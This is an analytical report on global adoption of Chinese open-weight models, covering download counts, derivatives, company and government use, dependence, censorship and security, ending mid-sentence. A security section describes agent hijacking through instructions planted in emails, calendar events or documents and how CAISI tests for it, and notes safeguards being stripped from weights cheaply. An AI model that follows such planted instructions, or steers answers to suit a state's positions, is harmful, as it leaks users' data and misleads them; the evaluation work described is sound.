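Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that developers can train a model on tasks that closely resemble a public benchmark. By their measure, K2.6 overtook Claude Opus 4.5 on agent tasks 4.8 months after Opus came out. They found that Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on their chosen benchmarks, but they still prefer Fable for their daily work. A company whose work differs a lot from public benchmarks should probably expect a gap longer than Raschka's three months.

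## Who has adopted Chinese open models

Outside OpenRouter, the best evidence for Demarais's view concerns Alibaba's Qwen, not Kimi. Developers download Qwen and build new models on it more than any other open-weight family, and scientists also use it the most. Airbnb runs it in customer support, and Singapore chose it for its national model. Kimi hardly appears in the download and research data, although Cursor, a popular American programming tool, built its main model on Kimi. These are all indirect measures of adoption, and estimates of China's share range from 17 to 70 percent, depending on what people count.

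### Downloads

The usual measure of adoption is downloads from Hugging Face. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) covers about 1,500 language models from November 2023 to March 2026 and assigns each to the country where its developer is headquartered. Hugging Face provided monthly figures for the leading developers up to July 2025, and Lambert and Brand have since recorded every public model's download total daily.

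By one count, Chinese models overtook American ones in cumulative downloads at the end of July 2025. Their lead grew from 23 million that August to 428 million in March 2026, when Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads, American models 723 million and European models 163 million.

Demarais's claim that Qwen had more than half of the world's open-model downloads by March 2026 is too strong for the cumulative total. Qwen had 942.1 million of the 2.04 billion downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked, or 46 percent. The claim fits recent months better. In February 2026 developers downloaded Qwen models 153.6 million times and those of the next eight organisations 71.2 million times, which gives Qwen 68 percent among the nine. (A similar comparison for December leaves out Google, so Qwen's share of the whole market was probably lower.)

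The claim that Qwen had half of downloads is harder to defend if it covers all kinds of models, not only language models. Hugging Face (2026) put the combined share of all Chinese models at 41 percent of downloads over the past year, so Qwen alone can't have had half.

Other counts differ even more. Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) looked only at recently uploaded models and found that Chinese ones received over 45 percent of the downloads in 2025. A study by MIT and Hugging Face put new Chinese models at 17 percent of downloads and American ones at 15.8 percent, according to the Financial Times, as cited in VC Cafe's *Why Open Source AI From China Is Eating Silicon Valley’s Lunch*.

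| Downloads counted | Chinese share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,500 language models, November 2023–March 2026 | 56% | Lambert and Brand |
| Recently uploaded models, 2025 | over 45% | Praas and colleagues |
| Models on Hugging Face, year to March 2026 | 41% | Hugging Face |
| New open models, MIT study | 17% | VC Cafe |

The counts probably differ partly because about half of all downloads on Hugging Face are of models made by individuals and loose online groups with no clear home country. Including these downloads in the total lowers every country's share. China leads the United States in every count that gives figures for both, but the lead ranges from one percentage point to twenty.

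Qwen's lead grew during 2026. In August, *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) reported that Qwen had passed 3 billion downloads in six months. *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (CCPIT, 2026) describes the 3 billion as a cumulative total across all platforms and gives 2.045 billion for Hugging Face alone in 2026. The cumulative total is the more likely reading, because otherwise about a billion downloads would have had to come from other sites in six months. The Hugging Face figure is still more than three times the combined total for Google (418 million) and Meta (227 million).

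### How automated downloads inflate the count

Hugging Face records a download whenever a program requests a model's files, even if nobody ever uses the model. Software teams run automatic tests each time someone changes their code, and many of these tests fetch a small model. A project that fetches Qwen's smallest model for 200 tests a day adds 73,000 downloads a year, while a company that downloads Kimi K2.6 once and serves a million customers from its own servers adds only one download.

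This favours developers of small models, and Qwen has many. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked. In February, six small Qwen3 models had a total of 32.9 million downloads, about as many as all the models from six other developers combined, including OpenAI, NVIDIA and Moonshot. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) adds that coding agents have begun to fetch models directly, which could inflate download counts further.

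Lambert and Brand removed unusual spikes from the figures up to July 2025 but not from later ones, and nearly all of China's lead dates from the later period. Some of that lead may therefore be automated traffic that they would have filtered out from the earlier figures.

Other errors work in the opposite direction. Hugging Face's count misses downloads from ModelScope, a Chinese site where people presumably download mostly Chinese models, and use through cloud companies that store a copy of a model and serve it to thousands of customers. Lambert and Brand argue that the trend is real because the other usage data they examined, including OpenRouter's, moved the same way. That is good evidence of a shift from American to Chinese open-weight models, but weaker evidence of Qwen's dominance, because DeepSeek led the open-weight models on OpenRouter.

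Comparing models of similar size removes some of the distortion and helps the American ones. Lambert and Brand sort models into seven size classes. In their lists of 23 May 2026, an American model had the most downloads in four of them:

| Parameters | Most downloaded model | Downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 billion | Qwen3-0.6B (China) | 108 million |
| 1–5 billion | Qwen3-VL-2B (China) | 206.8 million |
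| 7–9 billion | Llama 3.1 8B (US) | 152.4 million |
| 10–50 billion | gpt-oss-20b (US) | 68.3 million |
| 50–100 billion | Llama 3.1 70B (US) | 21.6 million |
| 100–250 billion | gpt-oss-120b (US) | 37.8 million |
| Over 250 billion | DeepSeek-R1 (China) | 24.8 million |

These are all-time totals, so they flatter Meta's Llama models, which came out in 2024. To correct for age, Lambert and Brand divide a model's downloads a given number of days after release by those of the tenth-ranked model in its size class at the same age:

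relative adoption = downloads after *t* days ÷ tenth-highest downloads in the class after *t* days

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 20.3 after 180 days, among the highest scores reported. After 60 days, NVIDIA's Nemotron Super scored 11.0 and a Qwen3.5 model in the same class scored 6.7, so the American model had about 60 percent more downloads by then. K2.6's predecessor, Kimi K2.5, rose from 1.6 after a week to 9.6 after 90 days. That is a success for a model of its size, though its 11.7 million total downloads are about a ninth of the smallest Qwen3 model's.

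### Models that others build on Qwen

Counts of derivatives, which are models made by altering an existing one, are harder to inflate by accident because someone has to retrain, merge or compress a model and upload the result.

Chinese models were the starting point for 10 percent of new derivatives in November 2023 and 70 percent in February 2026, according to Lambert and Brand. Almost all of that 70 percent was built on Qwen. Lambert and Brand rely on uploaders to label the original model, and they exclude derivatives with five downloads or fewer. By the summer, Hugging Face counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen and 82,506 of Google's models, in a report that Constellation Research quotes. Developers were adding 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day.

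In March, Hugging Face counted 113,000 derivatives of the Qwen family, or more than 200,000 if it included every model with Qwen in its labels. Alibaba puts the number at over 300,000. The figures probably differ because they define derivatives differently.

Few of these models have many users. About 85.6 percent of all models on Hugging Face have been downloaded fewer than 200 times, according to theCUBE Research, and 1.5 percent of the site's repositories account for 99.2 percent of downloads. A business that adapts Qwen for its own use may also never upload the result. The 70 percent is therefore good evidence of which models people like to start from when they experiment in public, but much weaker evidence of what businesses run.

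### Scientific papers

Researchers usually have to say which model they used, so their papers can be used to check adoption without relying on download counts. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) searched the full text of 21 million articles and found 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026 that used a language model for research. A program separated use from passing mentions, with 89 percent accuracy in tests. Dunivin also tried to exclude papers that used ChatGPT only to polish prose.

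Papers that use a single model family are the most useful for measuring adoption because their authors had to choose, whereas a paper that compares ten models will include Qwen regardless of its authors' preferences. In the first half of 2026, 16,125 papers used a single family. Of these, 44.0 percent used an open-weight family. Chinese models made up 60.5 percent of that open-weight use, or about 27 percent of all single-family papers. Qwen alone accounted for 22.0 percent, while Kimi appeared in 19 papers.

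OpenAI's GPT models were still far ahead with 44.2 percent, down from 80.9 percent in 2023. Google's Gemini had 6.2 percent and Claude had 4.0 percent.

Much of the scientific use of Chinese models is also domestic. After adjusting for other differences between the papers, Dunivin estimates that 37.1 percent of those with authors at Chinese institutions used a Chinese open-weight model, compared with 9.2 percent of those with no visible link to China. In the second group, an estimated 18.5 percent used other open-weight models such as Llama, twice the share that used Chinese ones.

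That is a serious problem for the idea of a global default, at least in science. Scientists aren't typical customers, because they care about being able to repeat an experiment years later, which favours open weights. A paper published in June may also describe a model chosen the year before. But neither would obviously make a researcher in Stuttgart less keen on Qwen than one in Shanghai.

### Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor

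The most detailed evidence about companies' use of Chinese models comes from US politicians who oppose it. In April 2026, two Republican-led committees of the US House of Representatives asked Airbnb and Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, about their use of these models (Jones, 2026, *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*). The committees added DoorDash to their inquiry in July. Their joint report of 20 November concludes that Chinese models are "already widely used across the American economy", but that much of this use is hard to track (House Homeland Security Committee and House China Select Committee, 2026).

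Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Lowy Institute's *The quiet rise of Chinese AI inside Western companies* points out that Qwen is only one of 13 models behind the assistant, so the 80,000 exchanges don't show how much of the work Qwen does. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company was "relying a lot" on Qwen, and later said that Chinese companies have no access to Airbnb's data.

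DoorDash told the committees that its engineers had downloaded or tested models from at least six Chinese developers. The company had put 25 families of Chinese models into use, each costing $5,000 or more to run, IANS reports. That puts total spending at $125,000 or more. The minimum is small for a company of DoorDash's size, but the real sum may be much higher. DoorDash has paid no Chinese developer, so it must run the models on its own machines or through another company. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists the three companies' uses as customer assistance, coding and taking inventory, and the last of these is presumably DoorDash's.

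Kimi's best-known corporate user is Anysphere. In March 2026 it launched Composer 2, its main coding model, to more than a million daily users of Cursor. Tunguz (2026) writes that within hours a developer discovered Anysphere had built it on Kimi K2.5. Because Anysphere altered the model, Composer 2 has to run on servers that hold Anysphere's version of the weights, not through Moonshot's ordinary API. Programmers in Cursor may use a model based on Kimi without knowing it, and this use doesn't count towards Kimi's total on OpenRouter.

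Amazon and Microsoft both offer Chinese open-weight models as managed services, according to Memorandum's *China Is Winning The AI War Washington Cannot See*, so a customer's data can stay in the United States.

Three companies can't show how common the use of Chinese models is. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) notes that the committees call the cases "illustrative, not exhaustive". The committees looked at Airbnb because its chief executive had praised Qwen in public. Spending figures don't help much either, since a company can use Qwen heavily without paying Alibaba.

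### "80 percent of start-ups"

Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, told The Economist in August 2025 that there was an 80 percent chance that entrepreneurs pitching to the firm were using a Chinese open-source model. His estimate is the source of the most commonly cited figure for business adoption, that 80 percent of American start-ups use Chinese models.

VC Cafe applies the 80 percent figure to all AI start-ups that pitch to the firm, but Memorandum applies it only to those that already use open-weight models. If a quarter of the start-ups used open-weight models, 80 percent of that quarter would be only 20 percent of the total.

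The narrower version is more plausible. Open-weight models from all countries combined had only about a third of OpenRouter's tokens in late 2025, and OpenRouter's customers probably like open weights more than most. The broader version isn't impossible, since a start-up can use several models at once. Either way, the figure is one investor's estimate about the companies that seek money from one firm, so it can't be applied to start-ups as a whole.

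### Governments and developers in Africa and South-East Asia

Singapore's decision to build its national model on Qwen is the clearest case of a government choosing a Chinese model. Malaysia's NurAI, which is designed to comply with Islamic law, was also refined from Chinese models, according to the Mail & Guardian. The newspaper's figure of 340 million people for NurAI's market counts potential users, not actual ones. Some national models end up with very few users after their official launch.

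Other governments want models built in their own countries. In 2025, South Korea picked five domestic companies and research groups to build competitive models, and in February 2026 three South Korean models were trending on Hugging Face at the same time. Hugging Face finds that people mostly use models in the region that produced them. Countries with strong AI industries may therefore never need to rely on foreign models by default.

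Most African countries don't have that option yet, so they are a better test of Demarais's argument. The Qwen-based model that handles 20 African languages shows that developers can adapt Chinese weights to languages that commercial chatbots serve badly, though not that many people use the result. Uganda's Sunflower, built on Qwen 3, is closer to everyday use. The Mail & Guardian describes a Ugandan model, evidently Sunflower, that gives farmers advice in Luganda and translates study materials into local languages.

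Munga reports that the developer of Sunflower has used Google's Gemma for newer work. Gemma's smaller models cost about as much to train as Qwen 3 but need less computing power to run. They also fit on a phone and can learn to handle speech as well as text, which matters where many people can't read. Munga found that African developers were turning to Chinese models in large numbers, but warns against reading this as "choosing China". Munga thinks they would choose American products if those served them better.

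Chatbot apps spread differently from open models because users don't have to download any weights, and American products are still well ahead among people who want to talk to a chatbot. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that DeepSeek's app became the most downloaded in 140 markets, including Brazil and India, in the weeks after its release, and had passed 125 million downloads by July 2025. That total includes people who tried the app only once, whereas Google's Gemini had more than a billion monthly users by October 2026.

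### Price, language and politics

Price is the best supported of Demarais's three reasons for China's advantage in the Global South. Developers in Africa and customers elsewhere both mention it. Fortune (2026) quotes a user who finds Chinese models "pretty close on code and research" and sees no point in paying $30 or more per million output tokens. But rich companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash make the same calculation, and in Uganda, Google's model turned out to be cheaper to run. Price seems to explain why people prefer open-weight models to expensive closed ones, and it favours Chinese developers mainly because they offer more good open-weight models.

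The evidence on language is weaker. Sunflower and the 20-language model are useful, but they show only that a Chinese model can be adapted. They don't show that Chinese models handled Luganda or Hausa better than American ones before adaptation, or that an adapted Qwen outperforms an adapted Gemma. Sunflower's developer had worked with both model families and chose Gemma for speech.

The House committees partly agree that Washington has little to offer, writing that the United States lacks an open-weight alternative "at the price and performance the market demands". This is truer of the largest models, where DeepSeek leads in downloads, than of mid-sized ones, where gpt-oss and Llama lead. Gemma shows that an American company can win over an African developer without help from its government. Airbnb, DoorDash and the African developers Munga describes chose their models for practical rather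 than political reasons. But Chinese developers can lose customers over politics. Hugging Face reports that Western organisations are increasingly looking for commercially usable alternatives to Chinese models.

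## Whether wide adoption becomes dependence

Chinese open-weight models are popular, but Demarais's argument holds only if they are also hard to replace. So far, most users seem able to replace them without much difficulty. DoorDash, which runs 25 families of Chinese models, told congressional investigators that it could move most of its uses elsewhere almost immediately, but that a model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months to replace, according to Bot Mutiny. Six months of work is expensive, but it is much less than replacing Huawei's telecoms equipment has taken, since American carriers are still removing it after six years.

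Even those six months may overstate the problem, because staying has costs too. A company that has trained a Qwen model on its own records must repeat much of that work when it moves to the next Qwen. What ties it to Qwen is only the difference:

extra cost of leaving = cost of moving to another family − cost of moving to the next version of the same one

Suppose, with invented numbers, that adapting and testing the next Qwen costs $60,000, switching to Google's Gemma costs $80,000, and Gemma is $2,000 a month cheaper to run. A user who planned to upgrade anyway would recover the extra $20,000 for Gemma in ten months. A ministry with no plans to upgrade would need 40 months to recover the full $80,000. Dependence is therefore most likely where people install a model and leave it alone for years, as governments often do with software.

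### Software and local models built on one family

Engineers shape their prompts, tools and tests around the model they use, and instructions that work well on one model may work badly on another. Hugging Face considers Qwen "embedded in the default workflow" of developers choosing a model to adapt (Zhang, 2026, *Alibaba’s open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot*). This describes a habit of starting with Qwen, which would become dependence if developers who wanted to start with another model found switching too expensive.

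A model trained further on local data is harder to replace than an unmodified one, because adjustments to Qwen's parameters, for example, are useless on Gemma and the training has to start again. But the data can be reused, and for a language such as Luganda the text and recordings are probably the hardest part to obtain. The Ugandan developer who built Sunflower on Qwen 3 later used Gemma for newer work, so at least one project has switched. Sharma points out that South-East Asia's main regional models mix American and Chinese bases as a hedge.

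Sharma calls today's dependency "shallow", since a ministry that can retrain on an American model next quarter has not committed to a Chinese one. The dependency would deepen if adapted models, tools and trained engineers accumulated around Chinese model families faster than users could migrate, or if South-East Asian developers stopped using a mix of base models.

Some users may not know that they are using a Chinese model. As the House Homeland Security Committee and House China Select Committee point out, a developer can download a model, adapt it, rename it and put it in another product without disclosing where it came from. Cursor's customers didn't know that Composer 2 contained Kimi until an outsider identified it. They could easily stop using Composer, but a bank with a Chinese model inside software from five suppliers would first have to find it.

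### Chips, cloud services and the next release

Free weights could also lead customers to buy hardware that is expensive to replace. In 2025 Malaysia announced a "sovereign" AI system that ran DeepSeek on Huawei chips. Sharma writes that the government withdrew the announcement within a day under American pressure. If the project had gone ahead, Malaysia could have replaced DeepSeek fairly cheaply, but only with a model that ran on the chips it had already bought.

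DeepSeek has tried to fit its models more closely to Chinese chips. In August 2025 it released a model in a number format designed for the next generation of Chinese chips, and chips from eight Chinese companies could run its spring 2026 model on the day it came out. But adapting a Chinese model to American chips takes only days, Sharma notes, so the models don't yet tie anyone to Chinese hardware.

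Evidence for a similar pull towards Chinese cloud services is thin. Tech Policy Press suggests that people who build on Qwen might send those services more business. But according to *China's AI competition strategy*, a comment from MERICS, a German institute that studies China, Chinese developers often earn nothing from their overseas traffic because the platforms that host their models take the profits. Sharma adds that African projects to build national AI rely heavily on American clouds. Strictly speaking, a customer who runs Qwen on an American cloud has a commercial tie to the American company but not to Alibaba.

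Sharma worries most about users depending on China for updates. Nobody can take back a downloaded model, but it falls behind as better ones appear, and its users then need the next release, which China might not always provide. Chatham House writes that Chinese government agencies have reportedly discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should be able to download the companies' model weights.

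Estimates of the capability gap from late 2026 give a rough idea of how far such a cut-off would set users back. By Raschka's measure, in early December the best American open-weight model was 84 days further behind the closed models than the best Chinese one was. A user who lost access to new Chinese models and switched to the American one would fall back by those 84 days. That is bearable for most purposes, but the calculation leaves out price and holds only if American companies keep releasing open-weight models.

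Users of closed models face a greater risk of suddenly losing access. Semafor reports that in June 2026 the United States abruptly put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, severely disrupting foreign companies and governments that used them. Users running downloaded weights could have kept working while they looked for a replacement.

### The Huawei comparison

According to Sharma, Huawei owed its position to cheap state loans that helped poorer countries buy network equipment they could not otherwise afford. A Samsung executive told British lawmakers that no profit-seeking company could match the prices. In return, China gained a leading share of declared 5G patents and enough standing to propose a redesign of the internet at the UN's telecoms agency. Its influence came from customers having to return to it as their supplier. Western governments feared espionage, but Sharma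 notes that no case of a state using a Huawei backdoor to spy has been publicly confirmed.

Removing the equipment has cost the United States far more than expected. Congress first set aside $1.9 billion, but approved costs rose to $4.98 billion.

Ethiopia shows how a customer's position can weaken. In 2006 it accepted $1.5 billion in Chinese state credit, offered through Huawei's rival ZTE, to build a national network. Mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years. But Ethiopia had awarded the contracts without competition and lost so much bargaining power that it later had to split the follow-on work between ZTE and Huawei.

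Ethiopia took years to bring in a second supplier for that network, while OpenRouter lists 20 companies that host Kimi K2.6, including American ones. If Moonshot refused to serve a customer, that customer could buy access to the same model elsewhere the same day. Sharma agrees that the comparison "genuinely fails" for the weights themselves.

Sharma thinks the comparison holds for everything built around the models, where many of the same companies appear in the same countries. Huawei has opened a cloud region in Egypt, launched an Arabic language model with it, and promised training for 300,000 people in Pakistan and 150,000 in sub-Saharan Africa. These are good reasons to expect dependence, but they are mostly examples of what China offers. Sharma names no country that has tried to leave a Chinese AI system and failed, and such a case would make the comparison much stronger.

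Enrique Dans makes a similar argument for CEPA, a think tank that works on relations between Europe and the United States. He argues that a country may download a model freely and still come to rely on Chinese chips, cloud services, updates and security systems. Dans adds that the most effective dependence is "one that seems rational", because China only has to be the cheapest and most convenient choice. But calling this dependence stretches the word if the country picks the cheapest supplier each year and could switch the next. Dans also sees a benefit in Chinese competition, which could break up oligopolies and lower prices.

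The House committees apply the comparison more literally. According to Smalley, they warned that removing entrenched Chinese models would take several years and cost taxpayers billions. But the foreword to their own report says only that replacing models that have spread into other products "can take months of work", which agrees with DoorDash's estimate. The committees' higher estimate might be right for a government that had also bought the chips and data centres.

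### How easily customers switch

OpenRouter's customers have repeatedly shown that they can switch models. K2.6 led the ranking for a week at most, and models from Tencent, OpenAI and DeepSeek have all led since. The week in September when OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna came first shows that developers also switch from Chinese models to non-Chinese ones.

Whole companies also switch models. Lindy, a San Francisco start-up, moved from Anthropic's models to DeepSeek V4, and its founder says this saved millions of dollars, according to 华侨网's *真香！西方巨头悄悄换上中国AI模型，物美价廉且开放权重* (2026), a Chinese-language account of a Financial Times report. People usually cite such cases as evidence of China's rise, but this one also shows that heavy use of Claude did not lock Lindy in, and heavy use of DeepSeek through the same kind of API probably would not either.

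Many companies avoid dependence by using several models at once. Siemens runs models from DeepSeek, Z.ai, American laboratories and the French company Mistral. Fortune (2026) quotes a warning against treating the trend as a wholesale migration, since companies are trying different models for different tasks. The Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026) likewise recommends that India use both American and Chinese systems and build domestic skills in selected areas.

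The turnover on OpenRouter is much weaker evidence about adapted models and government systems. OpenRouter exists to make switching easy, so it attracts people who want to switch, and most of them use models as their makers released them. Airbnb can't replace its customised Qwen by changing a model name, because no other company has a version trained for Airbnb's support cases. A tax office might also need a new tender, a new security review and staff training. Better evidence would come from tracking public bodies that adapted a Chinese model in 2025 to see what they use in 2028.

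### Political censorship

Adopters may get China's political restrictions along with the weights. A filter that a host adds to block certain questions or answers affects only that host's customers, but people who download the model and run it themselves still get any restrictions the developer trained into the weights.

*InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models would write social media posts on political subjects. It used 50 harmless factual claims and 50 factually grounded claims critical of China, such as the claim that its army violently suppressed the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989. It phrased each request in four ways, for 200 prompts per set. A model counted as complying if its post kept the claim at full strength or exaggerated it.

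| Model | Complied, harmless claims | Complied, claims critical of China |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 96% | 18% |
| Kimi K3 | 88% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96% | 41% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% | 77% |
| GLM 5.2 | 99% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 83% |

GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, treated the two sets almost the same, so Chinese models aren't always heavily restricted. GPT-5.6 Sol's drop suggests that some models are simply more careful with contentious subjects.

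Moonshot's own service blocked 55 of Kimi K3's 200 China-critical prompts outright. K3 complied with 24 percent, or about 48. Even if the service had let the blocked prompts through and K3 had complied with all 55, the total would have been 103, or 52 percent, far below 88 percent. So the outright blocks can't explain the whole difference. The rest could come from the weights or from a subtler filter, and Quelle and colleagues could not tell which. Their model list dates from 26 July, the day before Moonshot released K3's weights, so they presumably had no independent host to compare.

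These numbers also don't show how K3 answers ordinary questions. A model that explains what happened at Tiananmen might still decline to write a post about it, or might write a milder one, and both counted as not complying. All the prompts were in English.

The language of the question makes a large difference to how much these models censor. CAISI tested an earlier Kimi model, K2 Thinking, and found it highly censored in Chinese, at rates similar to the most censored Chinese model the centre had examined, but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) describes the same pattern. Of eight models that answered factually in English, six refused or steered the answer when asked in Chinese. One of Z.ai's older models answered all 32 sensitive questions accurately in English, but in Chinese it refused those on Tiananmen, Hong Kong and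 censorship. K2.6 came out between K2 Thinking and K3, so it may well behave similarly. Tests in Swahili or Hausa would be more useful than any of these for assessing Demarais's argument.

Several studies suggest that some of the restriction is in the weights. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026), researchers gave ten models the same requests set in China, another country or a fictional one. Chinese models refused substantially more often when the setting was China, and the gap also appeared among open-weight models, but the experiments could not separate the effect of the weights from that of the hosts' filters. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of answers about Taiwan, notes that DeepSeek R1's censorship carries over to models trained on R1's outputs, which a filter on DeepSeek's servers could not cause. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*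 (2026), researchers found a pattern of internal activity in Qwen3 and DeepSeek R1 that they associate with Chinese government positions, and wrote 30 questions to test how it affects the models' answers.

People who have a model's weights can change them, as Samm Sacks, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, points out in Semafor. According to the House report, someone could weaken the safeguards of Zhipu's newest model for about $4,400, cutting its refusal rate from roughly 95 percent to between 3 and 6 percent. Those were not political refusals, but if political ones are as easy to remove, a government with a few engineers could remove them.

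Bias is harder to fix when a model answers instead of refusing, because users may not notice it. Semafor gives the example of an economic agency that researches chip policy with an assistant based on DeepSeek. China's position on Taiwan could influence the answers, as a team testing for such problems found. To detect this, the agency would need to test the assistant on the subjects it cares about, in its working languages, and compare the answers with other sources.

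### Security flaws and data exposure

An attacker can plant instructions in the emails or web pages that an agent reads. If the agent follows them, it might send out private files or run harmful software. CAISI tests for this "agent hijacking" with 31 publicly known attacks and four malicious tasks, hiding the instructions in emails, calendar events or documents. For each combination of task and hiding place, it finds the attack that works best on the model, then measures how often that attack succeeds in new cases. The results therefore measure how well a model resists a prepared attacker, which is a harder test than everyday use.

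In an earlier evaluation, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models were more vulnerable to hijacking than the leading American ones. But it later reported in a summary that GLM-5.2 was potentially more robust than the other Chinese open-weight models it had tested. The risk seems to vary by model, so a buyer would learn more from testing a model than from knowing its country of origin.

In a letter to Airbnb, the House Homeland Security Committee and China Select Committee (2026) cite research by the security company CrowdStrike that linked flaws in code written by DeepSeek to political triggers in the prompt. The flaws could be an unintended side effect of political training rather than deliberate sabotage. A company can catch many of them by reviewing and testing the code, but moving the model to an American server won't remove them.

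Data exposure, by contrast, depends on who runs the model. Snehal Antani, who runs the security company Horizon3.ai, told Fortune that start-ups adopting Chinese models risk exposing their code and their users' data to foreign surveillance. That worry is reasonable for start-ups that send prompts to Moonshot, since Chinese law, according to the committees' letter, compels companies to give public security authorities "technical support and assistance" on request. The worry applies much less to a company that runs the weights itself. The committees accept that hosting the models on American servers makes it much less likely that user data will go directly to China, IANS reports.

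Developers who use OpenRouter are somewhere in between. Their prompts to K2.6 may go to Moonshot or Baidu unless they exclude those hosts in the settings.

### Standards and "token diplomacy"

Semafor calls China's effort to supply other countries with AI "token diplomacy", much like its earlier effort to supply them with ports, railways and telecoms networks. At a UN conference on AI in Geneva in July 2026, dozens of Chinese officials and executives told ministers from Pakistan, Zambia and other countries how open models could help their economies, but the heads of the leading American laboratories did not attend.

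Official standards could make Chinese technology hard to displace, which popularity alone does not. If many countries wrote a Chinese-drafted rule into law, companies would have to follow it whichever model they preferred. Chinese companies have already helped shape UN standards for facial recognition, and China led the drafting of UN rules for automated driving, which all the major car-making countries supported. But China won that influence through committee work. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, sees open weights as part of a strategy to bring Chinese technical standards to the Global South, though a country can download Qwen without adopting any Chinese rule.

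China's most ambitious step so far is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai. Its stated purpose is to promote cooperation and make AI "beneficial, safe and fair". Twenty-nine countries, including Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 (Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026)). The next day, President Xi presented the organization as an answer to the call of the Global South. UN Secretary-General António Guterres called it a "natural development" of an initiative Xi proposed in 2023, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

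Xi has promised to use WAICO to align technical standards, and Chatham House reports that China wants many more members. But Xinhua's account of the agreement includes no requirement that members use Chinese models or adopt particular rules. China is offering only about 5,000 training places alongside WAICO, according to Chatham House, while Huawei has pledged 450,000 across sub-Saharan Africa and Pakistan. If countries come to depend on a technology because their engineers are trained in it, Huawei's courses may well matter more than WAICO.

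Chan takes the spread of Chinese models seriously, but he wrote in his newsletter that China's AI diplomacy doesn't have "much substance". The United States has its own group of partner countries, called Pax Silica. CSET's *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* describes open models as a way for both governments to gain influence.

Some officials whom China is courting are hedging. Cameroon is testing a small model for civil servants on an IBM mainframe. Chinese companies built Tanzania's national fibre network with Chinese state loans. Nkundwe Mwasaga, who heads the Tanzanian government's ICT commission, told Semafor that America "leads the pack" in AI and China is catching up. He is developing a national AI system that will let local start-ups use either country's models.

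## Why Chinese companies release weights and whether they will continue

Moonshot decides whether to publish Kimi's weights, and Alibaba decides whether to publish Qwen's, although Demarais describes the spread of cheap open models as part of China's long-term strategy. The Chinese government can stop either company from releasing weights. A company might end its releases once it earns more by keeping a model to itself, and officials might end releases that still make commercial sense because they consider a model too dangerous or too valuable to give away.

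### Borrowed chips and free publicity

A company short of chips might give its best model away so that other companies can serve the customers it can't, as the launch of Kimi K3 shows. Moonshot unveiled K3 on 17 July 2026 and stopped accepting new subscriptions three days later because demand exceeded its computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. It published the weights on 27 July, and seven hosts were selling access to K3 on OpenRouter that day. Kyle Chan told the magazine that releasing weights lets a developer "unlock all that extra compute capacity that other people have invested in".

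Shao and Graylin (2026), in *Has the AI race shifted*, an essay in Fortune, treat the chip shortage as the main cause. They write that China's openness was "not the result of some grand strategy" and arose as private companies adapted to hardware limits. In their account, companies that released weights got help from researchers around the world and left much of the work of answering requests to foreign cloud companies. They also became known abroad, largely at those cloud companies' expense. (Shao founded AI Proem, the newsletter that makes the same case against a government strategy, so the two pieces are not independent.)

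The shortage can't be the whole explanation. Baidu faced the same American limits on chips from October 2022. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) describes how the company still pursued a closed-model strategy before it began releasing some of its flagship models. Meta, which could buy chips without export restrictions, popularised open-weight language models with Llama in 2023. Chan argues that limited computing power makes releasing weights more attractive to Chinese companies but doesn't fully explain their choice.

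Publicity probably explains much of the rest. In Tech Policy Press, Graham Webster argues that the attention DeepSeek received in January 2025 showed other start-ups that an open release could help them raise money and hire. Moonshot released the first K2 model six months later, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

Moonshot's benefit from outside improvements is harder to see. NVIDIA's compressed edition of K2.6 did make the model easier to run on NVIDIA chips, at no apparent cost to Moonshot. But K2.6's licence doesn't require anyone to share their changes, and a company that trains the model on its own customer records has good reason to keep the result private.

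### What Moonshot earns

Moonshot's annual recurring revenue had just passed $100 million when investors valued it at $18 billion, or 180 times as much. Open releases have made Kimi widely known, but Moonshot still has to turn that recognition into the sales its investors were expecting.

Moonshot sells API access and subscriptions, and it can keep selling them after other companies start hosting its models. Shao and Graylin therefore argue that open models can make money, since most users would rather pay for a managed service than run a model themselves. But two of the companies they name as collecting those payments are Groq and Fireworks, which host other companies' models. Hosts of K2.6 pay Moonshot nothing, so Moonshot earns nothing when customers use the model through them.

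Even K2.6's week in first place on OpenRouter was worth little. At Moonshot's list prices, the average OpenCode session of 2.7 million tokens would cost $0.74, which is about $0.27 per million tokens. If the traffic in the winning week had the same mix of input, output and cached text, its total value was:

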